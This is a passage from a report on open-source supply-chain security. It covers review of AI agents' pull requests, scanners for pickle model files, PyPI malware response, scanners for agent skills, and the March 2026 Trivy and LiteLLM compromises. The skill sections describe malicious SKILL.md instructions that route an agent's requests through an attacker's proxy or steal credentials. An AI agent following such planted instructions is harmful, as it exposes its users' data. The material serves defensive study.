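Published acceptance rates for agents' pull requests vary widely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of them, after review times similar to those for human work. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the rate ranged from 45% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes meant to make software faster. In five repositories, projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests, nearly all of them from Devin, and 80% of the humans'. The gap arose at the approval step, where someone other than the submitter approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests from each group.

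An accepted pull request may not have had an independent reviewer. In the projects that *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) covers, most pull requests were merged by the account that opened them, and the median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then merges it, that counts as an acceptance. So an acceptance rate of 83.8% is weak evidence of how a stranger's pull request would do at vLLM.

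In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. About 61% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%. Much of this low rate of human review seems to come from which projects use agents. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, their figures imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. Human comments on agents' work were more often instructions to an agent, though, so the reviews may not have been equally thorough.

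Oversight may also have improved. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%. But they warn that agents' work gets more independent review than people's only if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. For security, counting the developer as the author seems better, because a malicious developer won't report their own backdoor.

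### The new rules and their cost to newcomers

Few projects have banned AI-written code. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies from popular projects and organizations and found that 83.3% allow or encourage it. However, 67.3% require a lot of human involvement, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use. The most common penalty is to close a poor pull request with little or no review. Only 31.3% of the policies cover the use of AI for issues, bugs and security.

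vLLM wants contributors to disclose AI-generated code both in the pull request and in the commits. In its playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) refuses to put AI code that no person has reviewed into its main repository. Anyone who plans to generate many fixes at once should first get agreement that they are worth the reviewers' time. Transformers goes furthest of the three. Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers* asks first-time contributors not to use code agents at all, and warns that maintainers will probably close pull requests that look agent-written without reviewing them.

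GitHub has built some of these rules into its platform. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes settings that let a project turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators. Projects can also limit how many open pull requests an outsider may have, as vLLM does, and keep a list of trusted people who are exempt, which is a mild form of vouching. The terminal program Ghostty does the reverse, keeping a public list of people who have sent bad AI contributions that other projects can also use to screen contributors.

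GitHub's evidence for the caps is mainly praise from maintainers. One, at AutoGPT, said the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again. A cap on each project doesn't stop someone from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects. GitHub also plans to exempt people automatically, based on criteria such as an earlier merged pull request, the age of the account or membership of an organization. These criteria should keep out a lot of spam, but Jia Tan would have met all three.

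The rules are hardest on people who are just starting. Hugging Face considered admitting only older accounts or people with merged work, but decided against it because it would exclude new contributors. Yet its rule on code agents singles out first-time contributors. Transformers and vLLM both discourage tiny fixes, such as correcting one typo, which used to be an easy way to begin. vLLM offers people who write from a company or university address faster review of important changes, which doesn't help hobbyists.

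Newcomers were already becoming less likely to get their pull requests merged. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) studied tasks that popular projects had labeled as suitable for beginners. Projects merged 61.9% of newcomers' pull requests for these tasks in the second year of the study and 42.2% in the fourth. The study doesn't tie this fall to AI rules. Still, projects recruit reviewers from their contributors, so a rule that saves reviewers' time now could leave a project with fewer reviewers later.

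### AI reviewers

If AI agents produce more code than people can read, other agents could review some of it. PyTorch plans an automatic checker that compares each change with a fixed list of criteria. It expects this to work because an AI won't get bored or forget a criterion, as a person might. PyTorch also plans to copy a system from Meta that approves low-risk changes automatically, but only for maintainers who could already approve changes to those files. PyTorch says the system's approvals at Meta have been good but gives no error rate.

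The published studies are less favorable. Farrag cites research in which AI review comments on human code led to changes less often than human comments did. Duma and colleagues summarize other work, which found that AI reviewers can add comments without making reviews faster, and that they handle simple changes better than those that need a broad understanding of the code. If so, they are weakest on some of the flaws that human reviewers also miss. These results may be out of date, since models have improved quickly and PyTorch already describes agents as really good at discovering vulnerabilities. The studies also mostly count comments and edits. An AI reviewer that made 50 useless comments and found one serious flaw would do badly on that measure but still be well worth having.

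AI review should ease the volunteer's dilemma by reducing the work of checking changes, but it still costs money. Hugging Face found that running a quality filter over every incoming pull request used up its AI subscriptions within hours. An attacker may also be able to run the same AI reviewer in private and revise a backdoor until it passes, which is much harder to do with a human committer. Maintainers therefore have good reason to keep a person involved in reviewing any change from someone they don't know.

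### What review cannot see

When a pull request updates a dependency, the reviewer may see only a new version number. The new version could contain thousands of changed lines, which the dependency's own project may have reviewed carefully or not at all. If the build picks up new versions automatically, as vLLM's did with FlashInfer, there is no pull request to review.

Review also can't stop someone who has the credentials to publish. The second round of Ultralytics packages never went through the repository, and neither did the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026. To catch packages like these, someone has to inspect the files that users download.

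## Shared scanners for model files and packages

A registry can inspect files for all its users at once. One team writes rules for recognizing dangerous files, the registry runs the rules on every upload, and thousands of users rely on the result. Running the common tools takes a fraction of a second per file. Most of the effort goes into writing the rules and keeping them current, and that effort is about the same for ten users as for ten million. Shared scanning also avoids the volunteer's dilemma, because users no longer have to guess whether somebody else has checked a file.

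Hugging Face scans the model files on its Hub. PyPI leaves most of the scanning of its packages to outsiders and acts on their reports.

### How a model file can run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Most instructions are harmless, such as putting a number on the stack, where Python keeps the values it is working with. The two kinds that need more care are GLOBAL, which imports a function by name from a Python module on the user's machine, and REDUCE, which takes a function and its inputs off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

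A legitimate model file uses these instructions to call the functions that rebuild its weights. But they can also call exec, a Python function that runs text as code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless example, a file that prints a message and then loads the expected data. If a file stole passwords and printed nothing, the person who loaded it might never notice, because the model would still work.

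### Reading the instructions without running them

Python includes a module that lists a pickle file's instructions without running them. Hugging Face uses it to extract the imports from every uploaded pickle file, then shows those imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. The open-source scanner picklescan, which Hugging Face also uses, compares the imports with lists of dangerous and permitted functions. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, covers pickle and several other formats. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan* page, the scanner reads a file one byte at a time, looks for signs of unsafe code and rates the severity of what it finds from low to critical.

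A scanner with a deny list flags functions known to be dangerous and lets everything else through. The list can never be complete, because Python has a vast number of functions and every new package adds more. A scanner with an allow list flags everything except functions known to be harmless, so it will catch a dangerous function that nobody has thought of yet, but it will also flag harmless models that use unusual functions. Gaps in an allow list are easier to find because people complain about the false alarms, while a gap in a deny list may stay hidden until somebody discovers an attack.

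The security firm Trail of Bits makes an allow-list scanner called Fickling. In *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the firm reports that most of the top-downloaded models on the Hub use the same few imports, so a short allow list should cover most files.

Both kinds of list have trouble with functions that have both legitimate and malicious uses. Python's getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, is useful to an attacker, but many image-recognition models also need it to load. JFrog, another security company whose scanner runs on the Hub, tries to avoid this problem by analyzing what the code in a file would do. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog says that code inside model weights isn't always malicious.

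### What the tests found

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source scanners and their own, also called DITTO, on 1,051 pickle-based model files, 92 of which were malicious.

| Scanner | Method | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a deny list | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| picklescan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
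| Fickling | Allow list | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Allow list, then a language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files a scanner couldn't read, which makes some results look better than they are. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe and, judging by the percentages, couldn't read about nine others. picklescan's 0% also leaves out seven malicious files it couldn't read.

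Fickling flagged nearly everything. Qin and colleagues attribute this to its default list, which permits only a few of Python's built-in functions. They may therefore not have tested the list that Trail of Bits had in mind for AI models, so the result may be weaker evidence against Trail of Bits' argument than it seems.

DITTO uses an allow list only to choose which imports to examine further. It then gives a language model the instructions that involve those imports and asks whether they are a normal part of loading a model. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The test probably favors DITTO, since its developers assembled the files and included some chosen to expose the other scanners' weaknesses.

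False alarms matter so much because malicious files are rare. If one file in a thousand is malicious, a scanner with picklescan's error rates would raise about 288 alarms per thousand files, and only one would be real. A scanner with DITTO's rates would raise about eight, few enough for a person to look into. DITTO takes about four seconds per file instead of a quarter of a second, but a registry has to scan each upload only once.

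The labels on the Hub have a similar problem. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 files with scan results, from popular repositories less than about a year old. Hugging Face had labeled 5,840 of them safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected the 21 files labeled unsafe by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used getattr for ordinary reasons. Users who see "caution" on a third of pickle files will probably learn to ignore it.

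Scanners also do worse against people trying to get past them. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested ten scanners and four hubs in *ShadowPickle*, and one set of their malicious files evaded the scanners 63% of the time.

### Who writes the rules

Matthieu Maitre built picklescan and released it for free. piwheels' *picklescan* page lists 20 releases between late February 2025 and early March 2026, about one every three weeks, so anyone using an old copy is scanning with old rules.

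The other main tools come from security companies. Protect AI gives ModelScan away and sells Guardian, which includes its latest scanners and supports more kinds of model. The newest rules are therefore partly a club good, though Guardian also scans files on the Hub, where everyone can see the results for free. Guardian draws on reports from outside researchers who look for flaws in return for bounties, according to the *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI.

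Protect AI and JFrog get their names in front of millions of potential customers in return for supplying a public good. This is the kind of private reward Olson described, and it motivates a lot of scanning. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Scanners often raise false alarms, so the number of malicious models was surely much smaller.

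The companies have less reason to cover a format that few of their customers use. Depending on a few shared scanners is also risky, because an attacker who compromises one can reach everyone who runs it, as happened with Trivy in March 2026.

### What a "Safe" label does

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined five hubs for sharing models and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning. With Hugging Face's permission, they then uploaded six files that exploited flaws they had found in two model-loading libraries, Keras and Skops. The flaws had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face labeled three of the files unsafe and two safe. The sixth never got a final label because one scanner stayed in the queue.

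Both files with the "Safe" label were in the Skops format, which none of the Hub's scanners supported. One scanner reported "not a model" and another "No issue", so the Hub labeled the files "Safe". Hugging Face itself had introduced Skops as a more secure way to share models. The Hub also labeled harmless Keras models unsafe because they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models. Of these, 39 (73.6%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans files. The name of a setting also reassured people. When the survey showed a Keras command with "safe mode" turned off, 44 people worried that the model might run code on their machine. With safe mode on, only eight did, though the researchers had found several ways to bypass it.

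The survey was small and measured how people feel rather than what they do. Feeling more comfortable is also reasonable if the scanner works. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious files and users who inspect files themselves catch half. If they do both, and the two checks miss files independently, 5% of the malicious files get through. If the label persuades users to stop inspecting, 10% get through, which is still much better than the 50% that would get through with inspection alone.

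Few users are likely to inspect model files themselves, because checking even one can take a lot of work. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) checked a popular model that the Hub had flagged, from the text-processing library flair. They had to go through the file's operations and then read flair's source code to confirm that the model was harmless. Hugging Face tells users that checking is their responsibility and that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis.

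The label does the most harm when no scanner has actually examined the file. Labeling these files something like "not scanned" would be an easy fix. It would make the Hub look less thorough, but users would know which files still need checking.

### Getting rid of pickle

Model files would need much less scanning if they couldn't contain code. Hugging Face released a format with this restriction, safetensors, in September 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file has a short header describing the model's arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions to run, so there is no code whose purpose a scanner would have to infer.

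The format doesn't remove every risk. A file of weights doesn't include the code that runs the model, which the user has to get separately. For most language models, that code comes from a shared library such as Transformers. If it comes from the stranger who uploaded the weights, the user still has to trust that person's code.

Changing formats differs from paying for an audit. A firm does better by dropping out of the audit even if everyone else pays, but a publisher has little reason to stick with pickle once everyone else has left it. The switch is hard to start because publishers don't want to use a format that their users' programs can't read, and developers have little reason to support a format that nobody publishes in. Hugging Face could influence both groups because it runs the Hub and maintains Transformers. Safetensors files can also load faster, which gives people a reason to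 switch even if they don't care about security.

In March 2025, two and a half years after the release of safetensors, 44.9% of the Hub's popular repositories still contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. Many publishers had added safetensors but kept the pickle version for older software, which made the change easier but left the dangerous files available. Repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickle had more than 400 million.

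Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3% of the popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, which includes old repositories and rests on file extensions alone. Still, safetensors is now the Hub's default format, and it seems that most new publishers no longer use pickle, while many old pickle files remain.

PyTorch is still a source of new pickle files because its standard command for saving a model uses pickle by default (PyTorch, *Serialization semantics*, 2026). Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team on using safetensors in PyTorch itself, which would probably reduce new pickle files more than persuading developers to switch formats.

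PyTorch has made pickle files safer to load. Since version 2.6, its loader has by default used an allow list of the functions needed to rebuild plain weights and a few simple types of data. If a file tries to import anything else, the loader blocks it instead of only issuing a warning. The notice announcing the change, mikaylagawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change*, cites an incident in which an intern at ByteDance attacked training runs by putting harmful code into saved models.

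Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that the restricted loader would reject at least one file in 15.4% of them. People can turn the restriction off, and flair's developers did so for all their users because flair's models wouldn't load otherwise. Their choice is understandable, since users complain at once when a model doesn't load but rarely notice that loading has become riskier.

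Kellas and colleagues propose a separate allow list for each library, which their tool generates from the library's source code. In their tests, the tool blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. It still performed better than PyTorch's loader on the same models.

The restricted loader has also had flaws. A Debian bug report describes one, fixed in PyTorch 2.10, that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code. According to PyTorch, a file can still crash the program that loads it. But a flaw in one loader is easier to fix than gaps in several scanners' lists, provided users install the new version.

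### Malicious packages on PyPI

A new format can't solve the problem for packages, because people install a package to run its code. PyPI therefore has to find harmful packages and remove them quickly.

The outside researchers who scan new uploads to PyPI have a priority channel for their reports, and since 2024 ordinary users have been able to report a project from its page. When PyPI quarantines a project, nobody can install it while staff investigate, but staff can restore it if the report was wrong. This makes automatic quarantine safer than automatic deletion when trusted reporters flag a project.

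PyPI has published timings for two attacks on popular packages in 2026:

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

The totals are PyPI's own, and the first differs by a minute because of rounding. For LiteLLM, 13 users sent reports and PyPI's staff responded. For Telnyx, trusted reporters triggered the automatic quarantine, but the time from first report to quarantine was 45 minutes longer than for LiteLLM. Two cases can't show whether automation is slower, and a less popular package may take longer to collect enough reports. Automatic quarantine should help most when the staff are asleep.

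Even a fast response can be too slow for a popular package. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times before the quarantine, an average of nearly 800 times a minute. At that rate, quarantining them an hour sooner would have prevented about 47,000 downloads.

Few people staff this system. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's security engineer, and Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, worked with the maintainers of both packages. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, supports both jobs. Any security companies among the outside researchers can probably use what they learn in the products they sell.

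Removing a package from PyPI doesn't help a company that has already installed it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, therefore collects reports of malicious packages from PyPI and other registries in a public database. The reports follow a standard format, so a company's tools can automatically compare them with the packages on its machines. Finding a malicious package is a best-shot task, and the database lets everyone who checks it benefit from one researcher's discovery.

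## Scanners for agent skills and why their verdicts differ

Unlike a malicious package, which has to contain harmful code, an agent skill can do harm through plain-language instructions alone. These instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. When a user's request fits the skill's description, the agent loads that file and follows it with the user's own permissions. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a stock-analysis skill that used one line of settings to make the agent send every request through a particular proxy server. Whoever ran that server could read the user's queries and change the answers, and the attack included no malware for a scanner to recognize.

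### Why skills are hard to judge

A legitimate skill may need the same access as a malicious one. A skill that summarizes email and posts the summaries to a chat channel sends private data off the user's machine, which is what the user installed it to do. A malicious skill sends the same kind of data to a destination its description doesn't mention. A scanner therefore has to compare the access a skill requests with its stated purpose, which is harder than looking for dangerous functions.

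Flagging every powerful skill wouldn't help, because most skills appear to be powerful. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched the text of 64,324 skills on ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw. About 85% had wording that suggested at least one sensitive power, most often running commands (58%) or using the network (57%).

Some skills are hard to classify even after a close reading. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku TV devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill also accepted commands through Telegram without clear access control or proper disclosure, and ClawHub's automated verdict was "suspicious". A browser skill got the verdict "malicious" because it promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and other bot checks, though it might not harm the person who installs it.

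A skill can also change after the scan. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetched code or instructions from other sites while running. Two other registries, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, link to skills on GitHub instead of hosting them. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories. A stranger could have taken over the repositories' names and put new code there. Attackers have also copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

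### ClawHub's pipeline

In May 2026, ClawHub ran three scanners on nearly every skill. Static analysis searched the text and scripts for fixed patterns, such as dangerous commands, exposed passwords and downloads from untrusted sites. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, looked for known malware. When the VirusTotal scans began, OpenClaw said that ClawHub bundles each skill into one file, computes its fingerprint and checks whether VirusTotal has already analyzed it. If not, ClawHub uploads the file, and Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool that uses Google's Gemini model, also examines it.

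NVIDIA's SkillSpector combined fixed rules with a language model to examine a skill's instructions and the access it requested. Most of its warnings were about broad powers and poor disclosure, so a warning didn't necessarily mean that the skill was malicious.

ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, then gave all three results and information about the skill's origin to another language model, which labeled the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the labels that Koc and colleagues studied. The labels are therefore a model's judgments, and testing a scanner against them measures how well it agrees with GPT-5.5.

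ClawHub has since changed which scanners it uses. A late-November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and ClawScan's own analysis, but no longer lists VirusTotal. A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them.

### How little the scanners overlap

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills, the latest public versions on ClawHub at the end of May. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were assessing their own employers' tools.

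| Scanner | What it mainly inspects | All skills flagged | "Suspicious" skills flagged | "Malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| VirusTotal | Files, for known malware | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and requested access | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry, were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues also compared the scanners in pairs and found that, for any pair, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either scanner were flagged by both.

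That figure slightly overstates the disagreement. It compares static analysis with SkillSpector, which flagged seven times as many skills, so the overlap would have been only 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. SkillSpector flagged 79% of those skills, compared with 49% of skills in general. Static analysis and VirusTotal are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They overlapped on only 6.5%, so differences in how many skills each scanner flags don't fully explain the disagreement.

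Koc and colleagues see a division of labor between VirusTotal and SkillSpector. VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that ClawScan labeled malicious, and SkillSpector flagged most of those ClawScan labeled suspicious. But ClawScan had the scanners' results as input when it assigned labels, which accounts for some of this agreement. No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206 skills that ClawScan labeled malicious.

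### Many flags, few malicious skills

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. VirusTotal's results also varied between studies. It failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in Holzbauer and colleagues' data, from around March, while Koc and colleagues' figure for late May was 8.0%. The studies may have counted Code Insight's opinions differently.

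The researchers suspected that many of the flags were false alarms, because scanners usually read a skill without the software project around it. From the skills that both Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analyzer had rated high-risk, they sampled 2,887 pairs, each made up of a skill and its GitHub repository. A language model then read parts of each project and judged whether the skill fit the project. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

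This is good evidence of many false alarms but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 were safe. The model read at most 200 lines of the skill and the project's introduction, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files. A pair counted as suspicious only if the project itself looked bad, so a bad skill inside a legitimate project could pass. An attacker could also write a plausible project to go with a malicious skill. Two people checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but if one in 20 were malicious, a check of 18 would still find none about 40% of the time. The sample also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no repository to read.

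People who inspect flagged skills by hand find malicious ones at very different rates. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. In February 2026, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious payloads in a study of 3,984 skills, but did not have time to review every flag. Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces with a detector set to raise few alarms, and confirmed 131 as malicious, about 0.1%. The last two figures are minimums. The registries may also have removed many bad skills between the studies.

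The right verdict on a skill can also be unclear. In Etteib and colleagues' review, two security-trained reviewers examined 359 flagged skills, and their verdicts on 121 remained in dispute.

### What happens when malicious skills are rare

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. It caught 73 (91%) of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 (55%) of the harmless ones. More than half of the test skills were malicious, so most of the scanner's alarms were correct.

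Suppose instead that a registry has 10,000 skills and 1% of them are malicious. The scanner would catch 91 of the 100 malicious skills, but it would also flag 55% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 5,445. One alarm in 61 would be real. If a moderator spent ten minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 23 working weeks. If only 0.1% of the skills were malicious, nine of about 5,500 alarms would be real.

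The scanner's error rates depend heavily on the test. Truong-Le and colleagues counted even a single alert as a flag. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which used other skills and a different configuration, Cisco's scanner caught only 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector's fixed rules, without its language model, caught none of the malicious skills. At Cisco's rates from that test, the registry would get about 109 false alarms instead of 5,445 but would miss 97 or 98 of the 100 malicious skills.

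### Blocking on one flag or on agreement

A registry with several scanners has to decide how many flags are enough to block a skill. The table applies different blocking rules to the same 10,000 skills, using the rates from Truong-Le and colleagues' test. The rows for two scanners assume that both are as accurate as Cisco's and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for blocking | Malicious skills blocked, of 100 | Harmless skills blocked, of 9,900 |
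|---|---|---|
| One scanner flags it | 91 | 5,445 |
| Either of two scanners flags it | 99 | 7,895 |
| Both scanners flag it | 83 | 2,995 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' combined system flags it | 85 | 825 |

Requiring agreement nearly halves the false alarms but lets eight more attacks through. But real scanners don't make their mistakes independently, and they don't all look for the same thing.

On ClawHub, blocking every skill flagged by any scanner would have removed 52.8% of the registry, including more than 15,000 skills that ClawScan rated clean. It would have caught 156 of the 206 skills labeled malicious. Requiring flags from two scanners would have removed only 9.6% of the registry, but Koc and colleagues' figures imply that it would have caught at most 34 of the 206. Requiring agreement is a poor rule when scanners check for different problems. If an antivirus engine detects a password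 stealer in a skill, the registry should block the skill even if a permissions checker doesn't flag it.

Agreement is more useful between detectors that look for the same thing. Etteib and colleagues used one language model in two ways, giving it either the whole skill or only the five passages that had drawn the most attention from a smaller model. Of the 133 reviewed skills that both methods flagged, only three were clear false alarms. But they agreed on only 59 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills. A registry could reasonably block skills that both methods flag and have a person review the rest, if it has the staff.

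### Who bears the errors

Missed attacks harm users. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the company AIR Security found attackers publishing altered copies of popular skills. One malicious skill was still on Skills.sh in late November, and all three of its security audits were marked "PASS".

False alarms hurt honest authors first, because they can lose users. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a large skill library whose maintainers publish a document explaining which scanner warnings are routinely wrong. In one common case, a skill reads its own access key to call its own service, and some rules treat this as data theft. Authors have to write these explanations themselves, and a small project may not have the time.

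Companies that run a scanner themselves have to sort real alarms from false ones, as moderators do. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector's fixed rules on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings rated high or critical and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate and 269 were false alarms, some about skills that quoted an attack to warn the agent against it. The scanner also blocked nine of ten bad skills they had planted, so they kept it as a check before installation.

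ClawHub passes some of this work on to users. It asks them to read the findings before installing a skill marked "Review", and notes that the skill may still be legitimate. Each user is then supposed to repeat the same reading, though a shared scanner was meant to do it once for everyone. There is little sign that users share what they learn. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had no stars and no comments.

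A registry chooses the threshold for flagging skills but bears only part of the harm from false alarms and missed malware. A registry that mainly fears headlines about malware may flag too many skills and leave skill authors to deal with the false alarms, while one that mainly wants a large catalog may flag too few and leave its users exposed to malware.

### Specialists or poor detectors?

Koc and colleagues argue that the disagreement is useful, because each scanner detects risks that the others can't. Xiong and Zhang object that low overlap doesn't show this. Two scanners that flagged skills at random would also overlap very little.

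To test accuracy, Xiong and Zhang had two security specialists label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. They weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills whose exact files they could verify. A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that the specialists thought deserved a flag, VirusTotal caught 25% and static analysis caught 22%. The specialists would also have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

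Xiong and Zhang's figures imply that using all three scanners would catch only slightly more problems than using the best one, so the scanners don't seem to be mainly specialists. A flag from any of the three would catch about 65% of the skills that deserved one, only four points more than the language-model scanner alone, while the share of acceptable skills flagged would rise from 19% to 31%. VirusTotal and static analysis mostly repeated the language-model scanner's correct flags and added many wrong ones.

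The pool is small, and a skill deserved a flag if it needed human review, whether or not it was malicious. The results are therefore probably a poor measure of how well VirusTotal recognizes malware. Koc and colleagues' case for keeping an antivirus check for that narrower purpose is still strong.

Some of the disagreement is only about names. In November 2026, *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues) translated scanners' reports into a common list of attack methods. It compared four scanners on 386 marketplace skills and three on 317 malicious ones. In both groups, about 80% of the methods reported for a skill came from only one scanner. But scanners sometimes labelled the same thing differently. For example, one skill contained a command that downloaded a script and ran it immediately. Cisco's scanner filed this under supply-chain attacks, while another scanner, Caterpillar, called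 it data exfiltration and described it as remote code execution. A simple count of the labels would record this as two findings.

Gao and colleagues also warn that scanners can agree a skill is safe because they all miss the same kind of problem. The three passes on Skills.sh may be an example.

On this evidence, the scanners do specialize to some extent, but much of their disagreement comes from inaccuracy. New information about a skill seems to help more than another opinion on the same text. When Truong-Le and colleagues' system read only the skill's contents, it caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When the researchers also gave it a record of an agent trying out each skill in a sealed-off environment, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding the results of static analysis raised the number caught to 68, with no additional false alarms.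 Reading the surrounding project is cheaper, at about one cent per skill in Holzbauer and colleagues' study.

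## The Trivy and LiteLLM compromises of March 2026

In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and used it against projects that ran it. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines. LiteLLM ran Trivy where it could read the passwords for publishing new releases.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

According to Aqua Security's *Update* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated GitHub jobs in late February and stole a powerful access token. Trivy's team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. The replacement took a few days, according to the CVE record on Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) page, and the attackers could have used a working credential during that time to steal the new ones.

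On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. Many projects run Trivy through a GitHub action, a ready-made job, and choose the action's version by a tag, a label that the action's owner can move. The attackers also moved 76 of the action's 77 tags to malicious code, so even pipelines that kept using the same version tag could run it. The malicious action collected credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

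Trivy's team noticed within about three hours, but the altered action stayed available until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers, who still had access, put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry for container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded the affected Trivy images between 19 March and the early hours of 23 March. Researchers also found that someone had compromised the GitHub action for KICS, another free scanner.

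Dholakia and Jaff trace the attack on LiteLLM to a scanning job on CircleCI, a service that runs build pipelines. The job didn't pin Trivy to a particular version. All steps in the pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI and the container registries, so a compromised Trivy could read them.

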